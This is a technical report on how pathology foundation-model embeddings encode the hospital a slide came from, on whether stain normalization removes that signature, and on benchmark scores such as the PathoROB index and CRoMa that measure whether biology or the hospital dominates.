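In the 100/0 training set, the labels "tumour" and "from Radboud" are identical, so no training method could reliably learn the intended one without outside knowledge. The result shows which cue is easier to learn from these embeddings. It is poor evidence of how a detector would behave in a hospital, because few developers would knowingly train on such data.

The intermediate sets are more informative because they include counterexamples to the hospital-only rule, which misclassifies one training tile in six in the 83/17 set. The balanced experiment showed that tissue alone is enough for an accuracy above 90%, so a probe that used the best predictor would rely on the tissue. Kömen and colleagues still found significant drops at 83/17, although newer encoders such as UNI and Virchow dropped somewhat less than older ones.

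All the counterexamples in that set come from two slides, one normal slide from Radboud and one tumour slide from Utrecht. A probe with hundreds of weights could learn to recognise those two slides individually and still rely on hospital signatures for all the others. The single tumour slide also shows very little of how tumours vary at Utrecht. The drop therefore reflects both reliance on hospital signatures and a shortage of varied examples, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Real datasets with a strong imbalance often have the same shortage.

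Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested partial imbalance on more data. They used six encoders and four tasks, each with slides from two hospitals, and trained networks to combine all of a slide's tiles into a single diagnosis, which is closer to clinical use. They measured the imbalance with Cramér's V, which is 0 when hospital and diagnosis are unrelated and 1 when the link is as strong as it can be:

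V = √( χ² / (M · min(|Y| − 1, |H| − 1)) )

Here M is the number of slides, |Y| the number of diagnoses and |H| the number of hospitals. χ² is the sum of (observed − expected)² / expected over every combination of hospital and diagnosis, where "expected" is the number of slides there would be if hospital and diagnosis were unrelated. Kömen and colleagues' four training sets have V = 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1.

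Carretero and colleagues trained at five levels of V, the strength of the association between hospital and diagnosis, from 0 to 1. They redrew the training slides ten times for each test group. Hospital and diagnosis were unrelated in the test sets, so a model that used only the hospital would score 50% on two equally weighted diagnoses. Accuracy fell across encoders and tasks as V rose, and the fall was substantial for most combinations. The main exceptions were CONCH and KEEP, two encoders trained on images paired with text, when they distinguished lobular from ductal breast cancer. Averaged over the whole range of V, they scored between 86 and 91% on that task, while the other four encoders scored between 59 and 67%. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) had already extended the shortcut tests to 20 encoders.

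A test set with the same imbalance as the training set can hide the problem. Suppose a detector trained on the 83/17 set correctly classifies 99% of tiles that follow the usual pairing of hospital and diagnosis, but only 70% of the exceptions. If exceptions also make up 17% of the test tiles, overall accuracy is 94%. A developer would have little reason to look further, even though the detector would miss 30% of tumours from the hospital that seldom supplies them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) raises the same concern about Camelyon17, a related lymph-node dataset.

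### How common such imbalance is

Carretero and colleagues report how many slides of each diagnosis came from the hospitals in their four datasets, and Kömen and colleagues list the tumour stages at the five lung cancer sites. Cramér's V can be calculated from both.

| Dataset and label | Share with the label, by site | V |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon16, metastasis | 39% and 42% | 0.03 |
| AI4SkIN skin tumours, malignant | 51% and 54% | 0.03 |
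| TCGA breast cancer, lobular type | 17% and 22% | 0.07 |
| TCGA lung cancer, squamous type | 37% and 31% | 0.07 |
| TCGA squamous lung cancer, stage IIIB | 0%, 0%, 29%, 7% and 0% | 0.43 |

The first four labels are far less imbalanced than anything in the shortcut experiments. But Carretero and colleagues needed pairs of hospitals with enough slides of both diagnoses, so their selection favours balanced pairs. The stage IIIB figure falls between Kömen and colleagues' 67/33 and 83/17 training sets, and it comes from sites they had tried to keep clinically similar. Indivumed supplied 11 of the 14 stage IIIB tumours, and its purplish slides were easy to recognise in Dehkharghanian and colleagues' study. With only 14 cases the estimate is rough, but a model trained to predict this stage could gain a lot from recognising Indivumed's stain.

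Even complete confounding occurs in practice. Many TCGA institutions supplied only one cancer type, so a model that recognises one of these institutions can infer the cancer type from that alone. Complete confounding can also arise when a developer takes healthy tissue from one source and tumours from another. Less extreme imbalances arise because hospitals do different kinds of work. The reproducibility study gives the example of a hospital that mainly carries out preventive examinations and so contributes mostly healthy tissue.

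In the earlier example where the tissue feature contained as much noise as signal, V = 0.07 would give the hospital a weight of 0.04 and the tissue a weight of 0.50. At V = 0.43, the hospital's weight would rise to 0.24 and the tissue's would fall to 0.45. The hospital would then contribute about half as much as the tissue, enough to misclassify many borderline cases.

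## What stain normalization removes and what it leaves

Since many hospitals have a recognisable stain, like Indivumed's purplish one, an obvious remedy is to recolour every slide to match a reference before computing its embeddings. Pathology researchers call this stain normalization and used it long before foundation models existed. The two best-known methods, named after their first authors, are Reinhard, published in 2001 for colour pictures in general, and Macenko, published in 2009 for tissue slides.

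### The two common methods

Reinhard's method converts each pixel from red, green and blue to a colour space such as Lab, which has one channel for lightness and two for colour and roughly follows how people perceive colour differences. As *What Carries the Signal in Pathology Foundation-Model Atlases?* (2026) describes it, the method then matches the mean and standard deviation of each channel to those of a reference slide. A channel value x becomes

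x′ = (x − μ_source) · (σ_reference / σ_source) + μ_reference.

If a slide's lightness has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and the reference has 70 and 15, a pixel with a lightness of 50 moves to 55. Three means and three standard deviations determine the whole correction, and the formula does not distinguish between the two dyes.

Macenko's method models the dyes. A dye absorbs a fixed fraction of the light that reaches it, so the effects of two dyes multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which makes it possible to separate the dyes. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology*, use a version with these steps:

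1. Convert each colour channel to optical density, OD = −log(I/I₀), where I is the pixel's brightness and I₀ is the brightness of clear glass, usually 255.
2. Find the two stain directions. Each dye absorbs red, green and blue light in its own fixed ratio, so mixtures of the two lie close to a plane. Singular value decomposition finds the plane, and the outermost directions within it serve as pure haematoxylin and pure eosin.
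3. Work out how much of each dye every pixel contains.
4. Rescale the amounts so that strongly stained tissue, taken here as the 95th percentile, matches the reference.
5. Recombine the amounts using the reference's stain directions, and convert back to red, green and blue.

An invented pixel with red, green and blue values of 111, 66 and 110 has optical densities of 0.36, 0.59 and 0.37, using base-10 logarithms. If the slide's haematoxylin direction is (0.60, 0.70, 0.40) and its eosin direction is (0.20, 0.80, 0.55), 0.5 units of haematoxylin and 0.3 of eosin reproduce these densities. In red, for example, 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.36. Normalizing to a reference slide with 20% less haematoxylin and 50% more eosin changes the amounts to 0.40 and 0.45. If the reference directions are (0.65, 0.70, 0.30) and (0.10, 0.95, 0.30), the new densities are about 0.31, 0.71 and 0.26, and the pixel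 becomes 126, 50 and 142.

### Recognising the site without its colours

Howard and colleagues repeated their site-recognition test on TCGA slides recoloured in four ways: Reinhard's method, Macenko's method, conversion to grey, and conversion to grey followed by histogram equalization, which spreads the grey levels evenly. The average AUROC fell modestly but stayed above 0.85 for every cancer and method. In each cancer, one of the two grey versions lowered it most.

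The grey versions are also the most informative, because they have no hue and equalization removes most differences in overall brightness and contrast. The network must therefore rely largely on texture to recognise the site, and that texture can come from the tumour as well as from the laboratory.

Image statistics show the same pattern in breast cancer, where every texture measure still varied more between sites after normalization than any colour measure did. Texture differences remain because the two methods give all pixels of the same colour within a tile the same new colour, regardless of their position or surroundings. Recolouring therefore cannot sharpen a blurred edge, remove the block pattern that JPEG leaves, or shrink nuclei that look larger in a thicker section. Macenko's rescaling can correct much of the extra darkness of a thick section, but not the other effects of thickness.

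Some of the colour signature survives too. In Howard and colleagues' simulation with tinted slides from the University of Pittsburgh, the AUROC was 1.00 without normalization and at least 0.934 with each of the four methods. The tint changed hue, saturation and brightness, and neither Reinhard's nor Macenko's correction matches that change exactly. The team also estimated the correction separately for each tile, so it depended on the tissue in that tile.

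### Why k-NN probes lose more than linear probes

Kömen and colleagues used Reinhard's and Macenko's methods to recolour their tiles to match the average colour statistics of 500 tiles from the lung slides, then retrained their probes on the new embeddings. Accuracy in identifying the hospital fell for all nine encoders, but with most of them, linear probes still scored over 80% on the five TCGA lung sites and over 97% on the two Camelyon16 hospitals. The k-NN and nearest-average probes lost more accuracy. Kömen and colleagues infer that normalization weakens the dominant part of the signature and leaves subtler features that a linear probe can still use.

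A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose embeddings vary at random along 100 directions unrelated to the hospital, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. Tiles from hospital A centre on +c along one further direction and tiles from hospital B on −c, with a standard deviation of 0.2. For a typical tile, squared distances to others from its own hospital average about 200, with a standard deviation of about 25. Squared distances to tiles from the other hospital are larger by 4c² on average.

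At c = 3 the extra distance is 36, and almost all of a tile's nearest neighbours come from its own hospital. If normalization reduces c to 0.5, the extra distance is only 1, and a k-NN probe does little better than guessing. A linear probe with enough training data can still give the 100 irrelevant directions almost no weight. Its boundary lies 2.5 standard deviations from each hospital's centre, so it identifies the correct hospital 99% of the time.

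Normalization should therefore help image search and clustering more than it helps a trained classifier. *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025) offers some support. It measured slide-specificity, which is how much embeddings from the same slide resemble each other. Macenko normalization lowered it for every encoder, by amounts ranging from 5.5% for CONCH to 20.5% for PLIP.

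### Confounded training and unfamiliar hospitals

In Kömen and colleagues' tumour experiment, normalization helped most at 83/17 and 100/0, but accuracy at both remained far below that of balanced training, and at 100/0 it was still below chance. Similarly, in the earlier two-number example, reducing c always helps a detector trained on fully confounded data, but the detector still gets the reversed combination wrong until c falls below 1.

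Zhang and colleagues tested Macenko's method on seven encoders, including Virchow2, UNI2-h and H-optimus-1. It raised their AUROC on confounded Camelyon16 data without fully solving the problem, and Reinhard's method did worse. When the team trained detectors at some hospitals and tested them at another, Macenko's method made little difference and sometimes slightly lowered performance. On Camelyon16, performance hardly fell at the unfamiliar hospital, so there was almost nothing to gain. Performance fell more on the lung slides, but normalization did not substantially close the gap there either. These results call for some caution because Zhang and colleagues were presenting a competing method, but their result under confounding matches what Kömen and colleagues found on older encoders.

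Howard and colleagues' comparison of cross-validation schemes is somewhat more favourable to normalization. Without normalization, predictions for 36% of the predictable labels became indistinguishable from guessing when no site appeared in both the training and test data. This fell to 27% with Reinhard's method and 17.5% with Macenko's. But at least 84% of predictable labels still lost some accuracy with every normalization or colour augmentation method tested, compared with 91% when none was used.

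They still recommend normalization. Several earlier studies found that it improved accuracy on outside data, and reducing stain differences may make a network more likely to learn from the tissue. Normalization is also easy to apply, since it needs no diagnoses or hospital names and leaves the encoder unchanged. Developers can combine it with a statistical correction of the embeddings. Other methods may work better for networks that researchers train themselves. *Stain Consistency Learning* compared ten methods for outlining structures on slides and found little benefit from traditional normalization, but significant gains from varying the stain during training.

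### Learned normalizers

Newer methods learn the recolouring from example images. CycleGAN, for instance, trains one network to translate tiles from one laboratory's style to another's and a second to translate them back, and penalises both when the round trip does not restore the original. Many learned normalizers process neighbouring pixels together, so they could in principle correct sharpness and texture, but they can also add structures that were never in the tissue.

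Jabar, Torkpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Color Normalization Methods in Histopathology*, replaced parts of tiles with near-white pixels and checked whether 11 normalizers left those areas blank. Macenko's method left them almost unchanged. Reinhard's method and StainNet tinted them completely but added no texture. StainNet is a learned normalizer that treats each pixel separately, and it is unrelated to the encoder of the same name. Three other learned methods, Pix2Pix, StainGAN and SAStainDiff, discoloured 56 to 99% of the blank area and added texture. CycleGAN caused only a minor colour shift.

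The team then trained a separate nucleus detector with each of the 11 normalizers and tested it on six outside datasets. Every detector had an average quality score of 0.33 or 0.34 out of 1, so the choice of normalizer hardly mattered for this task. Scores varied much more between datasets, which also differed in magnification, tissue type and annotation.

The choice of normalizer may matter more for foundation models. *Staining normalization in histopathology* applied eight normalizers to colon slides and plotted the resulting UNI-2 embeddings in two dimensions. Macenko's method and those based on CycleGAN gave compact clouds of points, while Pix2Pix and Vahadane's method, another way of separating the dyes, gave scattered ones. The benchmark treats compactness as desirable for this dataset, but such plots distort distances, and a normalizer that erased real differences between samples would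 also make a cloud more compact.

*SemaNorm* (2026) trains its normalizer to keep foundation-model features consistent in order to protect the tissue's appearance. It argues that these features are a suitable guide because they are relatively robust to stain. But they also encode the hospital, so keeping them unchanged could preserve part of the signature that normalization is meant to remove. *SemaNorm* makes a stronger case for normalization in the many pipelines that do not use foundation-model features.

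### Losing diagnostic colour

Some colour differences come from the disease. A tile crowded with tumour nuclei is usually darker and bluer than a tile of connective tissue. If their mean lightness values are 50 and 70 and the reference mean is 60, Reinhard's method, applied tile by tile, gives both a mean of 60 and erases that difference. A single correction for the whole slide preserves the difference between tiles, but a slide that is mostly tumour will still become lighter relative to one that is mostly normal tissue.

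Evidence that stain normalization harms diagnosis is limited and mostly indirect. In the similarity analysis, Macenko's method also lowered disease-specificity, the extent to which embeddings reflect the disease, but by less than it lowered slide-specificity. Some of that loss may be harmless, because stain can make slides with the same disease look alike if they come from the same hospital. *StainPIDR* (2025) reported that normalization could improve performance on later tasks but sometimes reduced it. Howard and colleagues warn that converting images to grey, which hid the site best, probably discards relevant biological information.

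### Testing a finished tool under measured stains

Developers can also use Macenko's calculation to recolour test slides and see how a finished tool responds. Schoenpflug and colleagues turned this into a three-step protocol.

1. Choose realistic target stains. The team used PLISM, a collection of matching image patches from 46 human tissue types, and measured the stain directions and dye intensities for 11 staining conditions on seven slide scanners. They selected the weakest and strongest staining, plus two conditions in which the dyes had very similar or clearly distinct colours.
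2. Measure the stain of each test slide, using ten of its tiles.
3. Recolour the slides towards each target and run the tool on every version. The team changed either the intensity of the dyes or their colours, never both at once.

They applied the protocol to 306 models that detect microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair, in colorectal cancer. They had trained 300 of these on TCGA slides, using embeddings from UNI2-h, H-Optimus-1 or Virchow2. The other six were public. The test slides came from 738 patients in a separate collection, SurGen. On the original slides, the models' AUROC ranged from 0.769 to 0.911.

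| Simulated stain | Median change in AUROC | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | −0.005 | 0.045 |
| Strong | +0.001 | 0.044 |
| Distinct dye colours | −0.001 | 0.032 |
| Similar dye colours | −0.006 | 0.078 |

The typical model barely changed, but a few lost a lot of accuracy. More accurate models were only slightly more stable (correlation −0.28 between a model's AUROC and how much it varied), so a developer cannot judge stability from accuracy alone. Only ten models had an AUROC above 0.90 and a variation below 0.03. One used the older encoder CTransPath, with a classifier trained on slides from over 13,000 patients. Schoenpflug and colleagues suggest that training the classifier well can compensate for an encoder's sensitivity to stain.

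These figures may understate how much the models rely on stain, because AUROC depends only on how a model ranks the patients. Each simulation gives all the slides the same dye colours or the same overall dye intensity. If a model gives higher scores to purplish slides, turning every slide purplish could raise all the scores and push many patients over the threshold for a positive result without changing the ranking. Schoenpflug and colleagues acknowledge that AUROC misses such shifts. Their simulation also omits fixation time, section thickness, sharpness, compression and focus.

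One recommendation is for laboratories to measure the range of their own stains and test a tool at the limits of that range. In PLISM, the difference in colour between the two dyes depended more on the staining protocol than on the scanner, while dye intensity varied slightly more between scanners than between protocols. A laboratory can usually adjust its protocol at little cost, whereas replacing a scanner is expensive.

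## Measuring whether biology or hospital dominates an embedding

Linear probes can recover the hospital from almost every pathology encoder, even after stain normalization, so their accuracy gives a developer little help in choosing between encoders. Since 2025 several groups have proposed scores for dominance instead, which compare how strongly biology and the hospital influence which tiles lie close together. Most of these scores need two labels for every tile, a biological class (such as tumour or normal) and a hospital. The labels sort a tile's neighbours into four types:

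| | Same hospital | Other hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Same class | SS | SO |
| Other class | OS | OO |

An SO neighbour is evidence for biology, because the embedding placed two tiles of the same tissue close together even though they came from different laboratories. An OS neighbour is evidence for the hospital, because the two tiles show different tissue but came from the same laboratory. SS neighbours match the tile in both respects and OO neighbours match it in neither, so they don't show which influence was stronger.

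### Two scores called the robustness index

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* introduced a robustness index that divides the number of neighbours of the same class by the number from the same hospital. It adds up both counts over all tiles, using the 50 nearest neighbours of each:

R = Σ(SS + SO) / Σ(SS + OS)

PathoROB, a later benchmark from a partly overlapping team, kept the name but changed the formula:

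RI = ΣSO / Σ(SO + OS)

This report calls the first measure the ratio index and the second the PathoROB index. Suppose a tile's ten nearest neighbours are four of the same class from the same hospital (SS), three of the same class from other hospitals (SO), two of other classes from the same hospital (OS), and one of another class from another hospital (OO). Seven share the tile's class and six share its hospital, so the ratio index is 7/6, or 1.17. The PathoROB index divides the number of SO neighbours by the total of SO and OS neighbours, which gives 3/5, or 0.60.

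The ratio index exceeds 1, and the PathoROB index exceeds 0.5, exactly when SO neighbours outnumber OS neighbours. For the same set of neighbours, the two therefore always agree on whether biology or the hospital dominates. The margin can differ considerably, because SS neighbours count in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio and pull it towards 1. If the tile had 40 SS neighbours instead of 4, the ratio index would fall to 1.02, while the PathoROB index would still be 0.60. When the class describes the whole slide, as in the tests of the ratio index below, tiles from the same slide are always SS neighbours. The ratio index counts them, but PathoROB excludes them before selecting neighbours.

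The PathoROB index runs from 0 to 1, whereas the ratio has no upper limit. De Jong and colleagues write that the ratio would approach infinity for an embedding organised entirely by biology. On their own tiles, the highest realistic value is about 4, because about a quarter of a tile's neighbours would come from its own hospital by chance, even if every neighbour had the right class and the hospital had no influence. Neighbours drawn at random from their tiles would give a ratio of about 1, so a value near 1 can mean either that biology and hospital both have strong, balanced influences or that neither has any.

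### Errors caused by tiles from the same centre

De Jong and colleagues used TCGA slides of five cancers (breast, colon, liver, stomach and squamous cell lung cancer) from five medical centres. Slides existed for 20 of the 25 combinations of cancer and centre. The team took ten slides from each available combination and ten tiles from each slide, 2,000 tiles in all. They chose tiles that showed ordinary tissue, so predicting the cancer type amounts to recognising the organ. Some tiles may not contain enough detail to identify the organ.

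Virchow2 was the only encoder with a ratio index above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and Virchow scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74. The centre's influence extended beyond close neighbours. Even among the most distant tiles, two tiles were less likely to come from the same centre the farther apart they were.

The team then tested whether the centre contributes to wrong predictions. They used a k-NN classifier to predict each tile's cancer type and collected its mistakes. De Jong and colleagues use the term same-center confounders for neighbours that belong to the wrongly predicted class and come from the misclassified tile's own centre. They limited this analysis to breast and colon cancer, which all five centres had supplied, so that a fifth of the neighbours from the wrongly predicted class would come from the tile's own centre if the centre had no influence. The actual share was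 higher with every encoder. With Phikon-v2, the closest neighbours from the wrongly predicted class came from the tile's own centre more than 95% of the time.

De Jong and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation for all these predictions, but do not state that they kept all tiles from a slide in the same fold. If they assigned tiles to folds at random, each tile would have had about seven others from its own slide in the training data. Their linear classifiers identified the centre of 93 to 99% of tiles across the ten foundation models. Some of that accuracy, and some of their accuracy for cancer type, may come from recognising individual slides.

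The result on same-center confounders is safer, because leakage between folds cannot produce them. All tiles from a slide have the same cancer label, so a neighbour with the wrong label must come from a different slide, and almost certainly from a different patient. If anything, leakage would prevent some errors, because same-slide neighbours vote for the right class.

De Jong and colleagues also tested logistic regression, which does not rely on raw distances. It tended to misclassify the tiles that k-NN often got wrong because of the centre. This is only weak evidence that the centre caused both methods' errors, since a tile with little recognisable tissue would be difficult for either.

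### PathoROB

Kömen and colleagues released PathoROB as a preprint in July 2025 and published it in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. The benchmark has three measures, including the PathoROB index, and four datasets covering 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. The team tested 20 foundation models with it. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several team members work, the datasets contain around 100,000 tiles, and linear probes identified the hospital with 88 to 98% accuracy. In one example, a classifier that had learned to associate a hospital with healthy tissue confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile from that hospital as normal.

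The datasets come from three public sources. Camelyon supplies lymph-node tiles, and a collection known as Tolkach ESCA supplies tiles from the oesophagus. TCGA supplies two datasets. One combines four cancer types with four centres, and the other consists of 94 small sets, each with two cancer types from two centres. Grisi and colleagues recalculated the index for 20 encoders, a slightly later selection. The table covers three of the four datasets:

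| | Camelyon | TCGA, 4 × 4 | Tolkach ESCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | Tumour and normal | Breast, colon and two lung cancers | Six tissue classes |
| Centres | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Tiles | 20,400 | 5,760 | 9,000 |
| Neighbours counted (k) | 11 | 71 | 61 |
| Lowest and highest index | 0.01 and 0.84 | 0.46 and 0.90 | 0.62 and 0.96 |
| Index for random neighbours | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

The last row is easy to calculate because every combination of class and centre contributes the same number of tiles. In Tolkach ESCA, each tile's class appears at two other centres, while its own centre has five other classes, so random neighbours would be SO two times for every five times they were OS. The same index value is therefore a better result on Tolkach ESCA than on the other two datasets.

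*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that the 20 models in the original study scored between 0.463 and 0.877 and that none was fully robust. Those scores are not comparable with De Jong and colleagues' 0.74 to 1.2, because they come from a different formula. UNI, Phikon and Phikon-v2 all fell below break-even on the ratio index but scored above it on PathoROB's four TCGA cancers, at 0.67, 0.58 and 0.55 respectively. Both formulas break even under the same condition, so the difference must come from the tiles, the centres or the way each study selects neighbours. Whether the hospital dominates an embedding therefore depends on both the encoder and the dataset.

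Some of PathoROB's developers work for Aignostics, a Berlin company that develops pathology foundation models. De Jong, who devised the ratio index independently, later joined the company. BIFOLD reports that Aignostics uses PathoROB to demonstrate the robustness of Atlas 2, a model it released with the Mayo Clinic in January 2026. This is a potential conflict of interest, but the data and code are public, so other groups can check the results, and several have used the benchmark. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) applied it to ten encoders, and *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* compared its results with those published for 23 models. Both papers also modified encoders to make them more robust, so anything the index misses could influence how developers train encoders.

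### Most Camelyon tiles do not count

Grisi and colleagues accept the comparison of SO with OS neighbours but object to how the PathoROB index counts them. The index ignores how far away each neighbour is, and it reduces a whole dataset to one number, which can hide groups of tiles on which the hospital dominates. It also leaves out tiles with no SO or OS neighbours among their k nearest. On Camelyon, only 10 to 46% of tiles contributed to the index, depending on the encoder.

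The cause is PathoROB's rule for choosing k, which finds the k at which a k-NN classifier best predicts the tissue for each encoder and takes the median across encoders. A tile's closest neighbours are mostly of the same tissue from the same hospital (SS). They are ideal for classifying the tile but contribute nothing to the index. On Camelyon the rule gives k = 11, and 86 to 93% of the 11 nearest neighbours are SS. The nearest SO or OS neighbour typically ranks about 149th among the 20,400 tiles.

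UNI's index of 0.11 on Camelyon is therefore based on fewer than one tile in ten. Those tiles are probably unusual, since each has a much closer neighbour from another class or hospital than most tiles do. Two encoders' scores can also be based on largely different tiles. The problem is much smaller on the other datasets, where k is larger. At least 99% of tiles contributed on the TCGA dataset and 67 to 100% on Tolkach ESCA.

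To find out whether ignoring distance was the main weakness, Grisi and colleagues built a version called MaRI (margin-aware robustness index). It replaces each count of 1 with a weight that shrinks as the neighbour's distance d grows:

w = exp(−d/τ)

Here τ is the median distance to SO and OS neighbours for that encoder. Weighting changed the results very little. On Camelyon, no encoder's score moved by more than 0.07, and the ranking was almost identical (rank correlation 0.99). Weighting can only matter for tiles with both types of neighbour within the limit, and for the median encoder these were 4.6% of the tiles that counted.

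### A margin for every tile

Their main proposal, the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa), has no fixed limit. For each tile, it searches outward until it has found the five nearest SO neighbours and the five nearest OS neighbours, however far away they are. It then compares the two average distances:

CRoMa = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

The distances are cosine distances, which depend on the angle between two embeddings. If a tile's SO neighbours are 0.2 away on average and its OS neighbours 0.3 away, its margin is (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.3 + 0.2), or 0.20. A positive margin means biology dominates around that tile, and a negative one means the hospital does. Multiplying all distances by the same factor leaves the margin unchanged, so an encoder cannot raise its margin by spreading its embeddings more widely.

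For the earlier two-number example embedding, the same calculation with ordinary distances gives a margin of (1 − c)/(1 + c), where c is the strength of the stain feature. The margin is 0.33 at c = 0.5, zero at c = 1 and −0.50 at c = 3.

The table gives Camelyon results for eight of the 20 pathology encoders and for DINOv2-B, which was trained on ordinary photographs. The hospital column gives the balanced accuracy of a k-NN probe.

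| Encoder | Hospital accuracy | PathoROB index | Tiles that count towards it | Median CRoMa | Tiles with CRoMa of 0 or less | Mean of lowest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 95.7% | 0.81 | 31% | 0.20 | 13% | −0.11 |
| CONCH | 95.4% | 0.66 | 36% | 0.20 | 23% | −0.20 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 92.7% | 0.84 | 38% | 0.19 | 9% | −0.07 |
| Midnight-12k | 97.7% | 0.48 | 20% | 0.11 | 35% | −0.35 |
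| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 0.52 | 13% | 0.04 | 37% | −0.21 |
| UNI | 99.9% | 0.11 | 10% | −0.03 | 65% | −0.22 |
| Phikon-v2 | 99.9% | 0.02 | 17% | −0.21 | 93% | −0.50 |
| Hibou-L | 100.0% | 0.01 | 12% | −0.44 | 99% | −0.66 |
| DINOv2-B | 91.2% | 0.56 | 68% | 0.05 | 35% | −0.18 |

In Virchow2's embeddings, a typical tile is closer to tiles of the same tissue from the other hospital than to tiles of the other tissue from the same hospital, which are 1.5 times as far away. The reverse is true in Hibou-L's embeddings, where tiles of the same tissue from the other hospital are about 2.6 times as far away as tiles of the other tissue from the same hospital.

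CRoMa and the PathoROB index rank the 20 encoders similarly, with a correlation of 0.95, but they can give different impressions of a single encoder. On Camelyon, biology dominates in nine encoders by the PathoROB index and in 13 by median CRoMa. UNI's median CRoMa of −0.03 is nearly a tie, since it means that for a typical tile, the competing tiles from the same hospital are only about 6% closer. Its PathoROB index of 0.11 makes the hospital's dominance look overwhelming, because counting neighbours turns a small but consistent difference in distance into a lopsided score.

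No encoder was robust on every tile, and a developer who looked only at the median would miss the failures. Virchow2 and CONCH had the same median, but the hospital dominated on many more tiles for CONCH, and the margins on those tiles were worse. In the most fragile tenth of tiles, the average margin was negative for all 20 encoders on all three datasets.

Some of that fragile tail may come from labelling rather than the hospital. If an annotator marked a normal tile as tumour by mistake, the most similar normal tiles from the same hospital would count as OS and the tumour tiles from the other hospital as SO. The tile would then have a strongly negative margin even with a perfect encoder. Tiles on the edge of a tumour could behave similarly. Pathologists would have to review the lowest-margin tiles to determine how much of the tail comes from labelling. Grisi and colleagues suggest checking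 whether low-margin tiles cluster in particular hospitals or patient groups, but did not do so.

A good margin is not enough to recommend an encoder. DINOv2-B has a higher median margin than 11 of the 20 pathology encoders, but it was worse than all 20 at telling tumour from normal tissue. An encoder that captures less information overall can look robust because it also captures less about the hospital. The scores are therefore most useful for comparing encoders that recognise the tissue about equally well.

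Encoder rankings by median CRoMa were stable across the three datasets, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. Margins were higher outside Camelyon. Only one encoder, Prost40M, had a negative median on the TCGA dataset, and none did on Tolkach ESCA. The main exception to the stable rankings was Midnight-12k, which came seventh on Camelyon but first on the other two. Its developers pretrained it only on TCGA slides, which may have inflated its TCGA result, although it also led on Tolkach ESCA after the team removed the TCGA cases.

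### How well the scores predict shortcuts

Grisi and colleagues also found that a much simpler measure, the accuracy with which a k-NN probe identifies the hospital, ranks the encoders almost as well. On Camelyon, this accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.94 with median CRoMa and −0.95 with the PathoROB index, so the hospital tended to dominate more in encoders where it was easier to identify.

Decodability and dominance are still different things. A k-NN probe depends on which tiles are close together, so, unlike a linear probe, it already measures something related to dominance. Most of the encoders also recognised tumour tissue almost equally well, so they differed mainly in their hospital signal. DINOv2-B is an exception. It has the lowest hospital accuracy in the table but only a middling margin, because it separates the tissues less well. For a rough ranking of good encoders, though,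 a developer needs only hospital names, not diagnoses. CRoMa adds a score for each tile.

A dominance score is more useful if it predicts how a finished classifier will behave. Grisi and colleagues tested whether it does on all 20 encoders with PathoROB's shortcut protocol, a larger version of the Camelyon experiment described earlier. They trained linear probes to recognise the tissue and raised Cramér's V, the strength of the association between class and hospital, in steps from 0 to 1. They kept the training set size and the totals for each class and hospital fixed, and changed only how classes and hospitals were paired. They repeated this 20 times with different samples. The test sets were balanced and came either from the training hospitals or from new ones.

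PathoROB summarises the damage as the average percentage by which accuracy falls from its level at V = 0. Grisi and colleagues point out that this treats very different failures as equal. If accuracy on a two-class task falls from 0.60 to 0.50, the loss is 16.7%, and the probe is reduced to guessing. A fall from 0.95 to 0.79 is also a loss of 16.7%, but the probe is still useful. They therefore divide the change by the accuracy above chance that the probe had to begin with:

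g(V) = [a(V) − a(0)] / [a(0) − chance]

Here a(V) is the accuracy at a given V. In the two cases g is −1.00 and −0.35. Averaging g over the whole range of V gives one figure per encoder.

On test tiles from the training hospitals, a higher median CRoMa went with smaller losses, as already noted for Camelyon. The rank correlation was slightly stronger on the TCGA dataset and Tolkach ESCA (0.93 on both) than on Camelyon (0.88). The PathoROB index did about as well, at 0.86 to 0.92, despite the tiles it leaves out. The critique of the index therefore matters little in practice if the aim is only to choose the encoder least prone to shortcuts. The k-NN hospital probe gives nearly the same ranking on Camelyon, so it should predict the losses there nearly as well.

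At new hospitals, the correlations between CRoMa and the losses fell to 0.64 on Camelyon, 0.85 on TCGA and 0.77 on Tolkach ESCA. Losses there also reflect unfamiliar images, whereas the scores relate mainly to the shortcut. The scores compare encoders with each other but provide no threshold for how high a margin must be before a tool is safe to use.

*Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* offers a partial check on other data, testing ten encoders across centres and scanners in two collections, SemiCOL and BEETLE. Tumour detection on whole SemiCOL slides remained accurate, but performance at sorting BEETLE tiles into several tissue classes fell clearly. Virchow2 and UNI2-h held up best, while Hibou-L and Phikon-v2 lost the most. These results match the CRoMa ranking for all but UNI2-h, which did better than its tenth place on Camelyon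 would suggest.

### Whole slides and individual prostate biopsies

Most tools must judge a patient's whole slide rather than a single tile, so some foundation models combine all of a slide's tile embeddings into one. Grisi and colleagues assembled PCaBiop to test four of these models. The dataset contains 1,000 prostate biopsies from Radboud in the Netherlands and Karolinska in Sweden, with equal numbers of benign and cancerous slides from each centre.

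A probe identified the centre almost perfectly from all four models' embeddings. The median CRoMa was positive only for PRISM, at 0.26. It was slightly negative for MOOZY, −0.30 for TITAN and −0.41 for Prov-GigaPath. Combining many tiles therefore does not necessarily average out the centre's signature, which is present throughout the slide.

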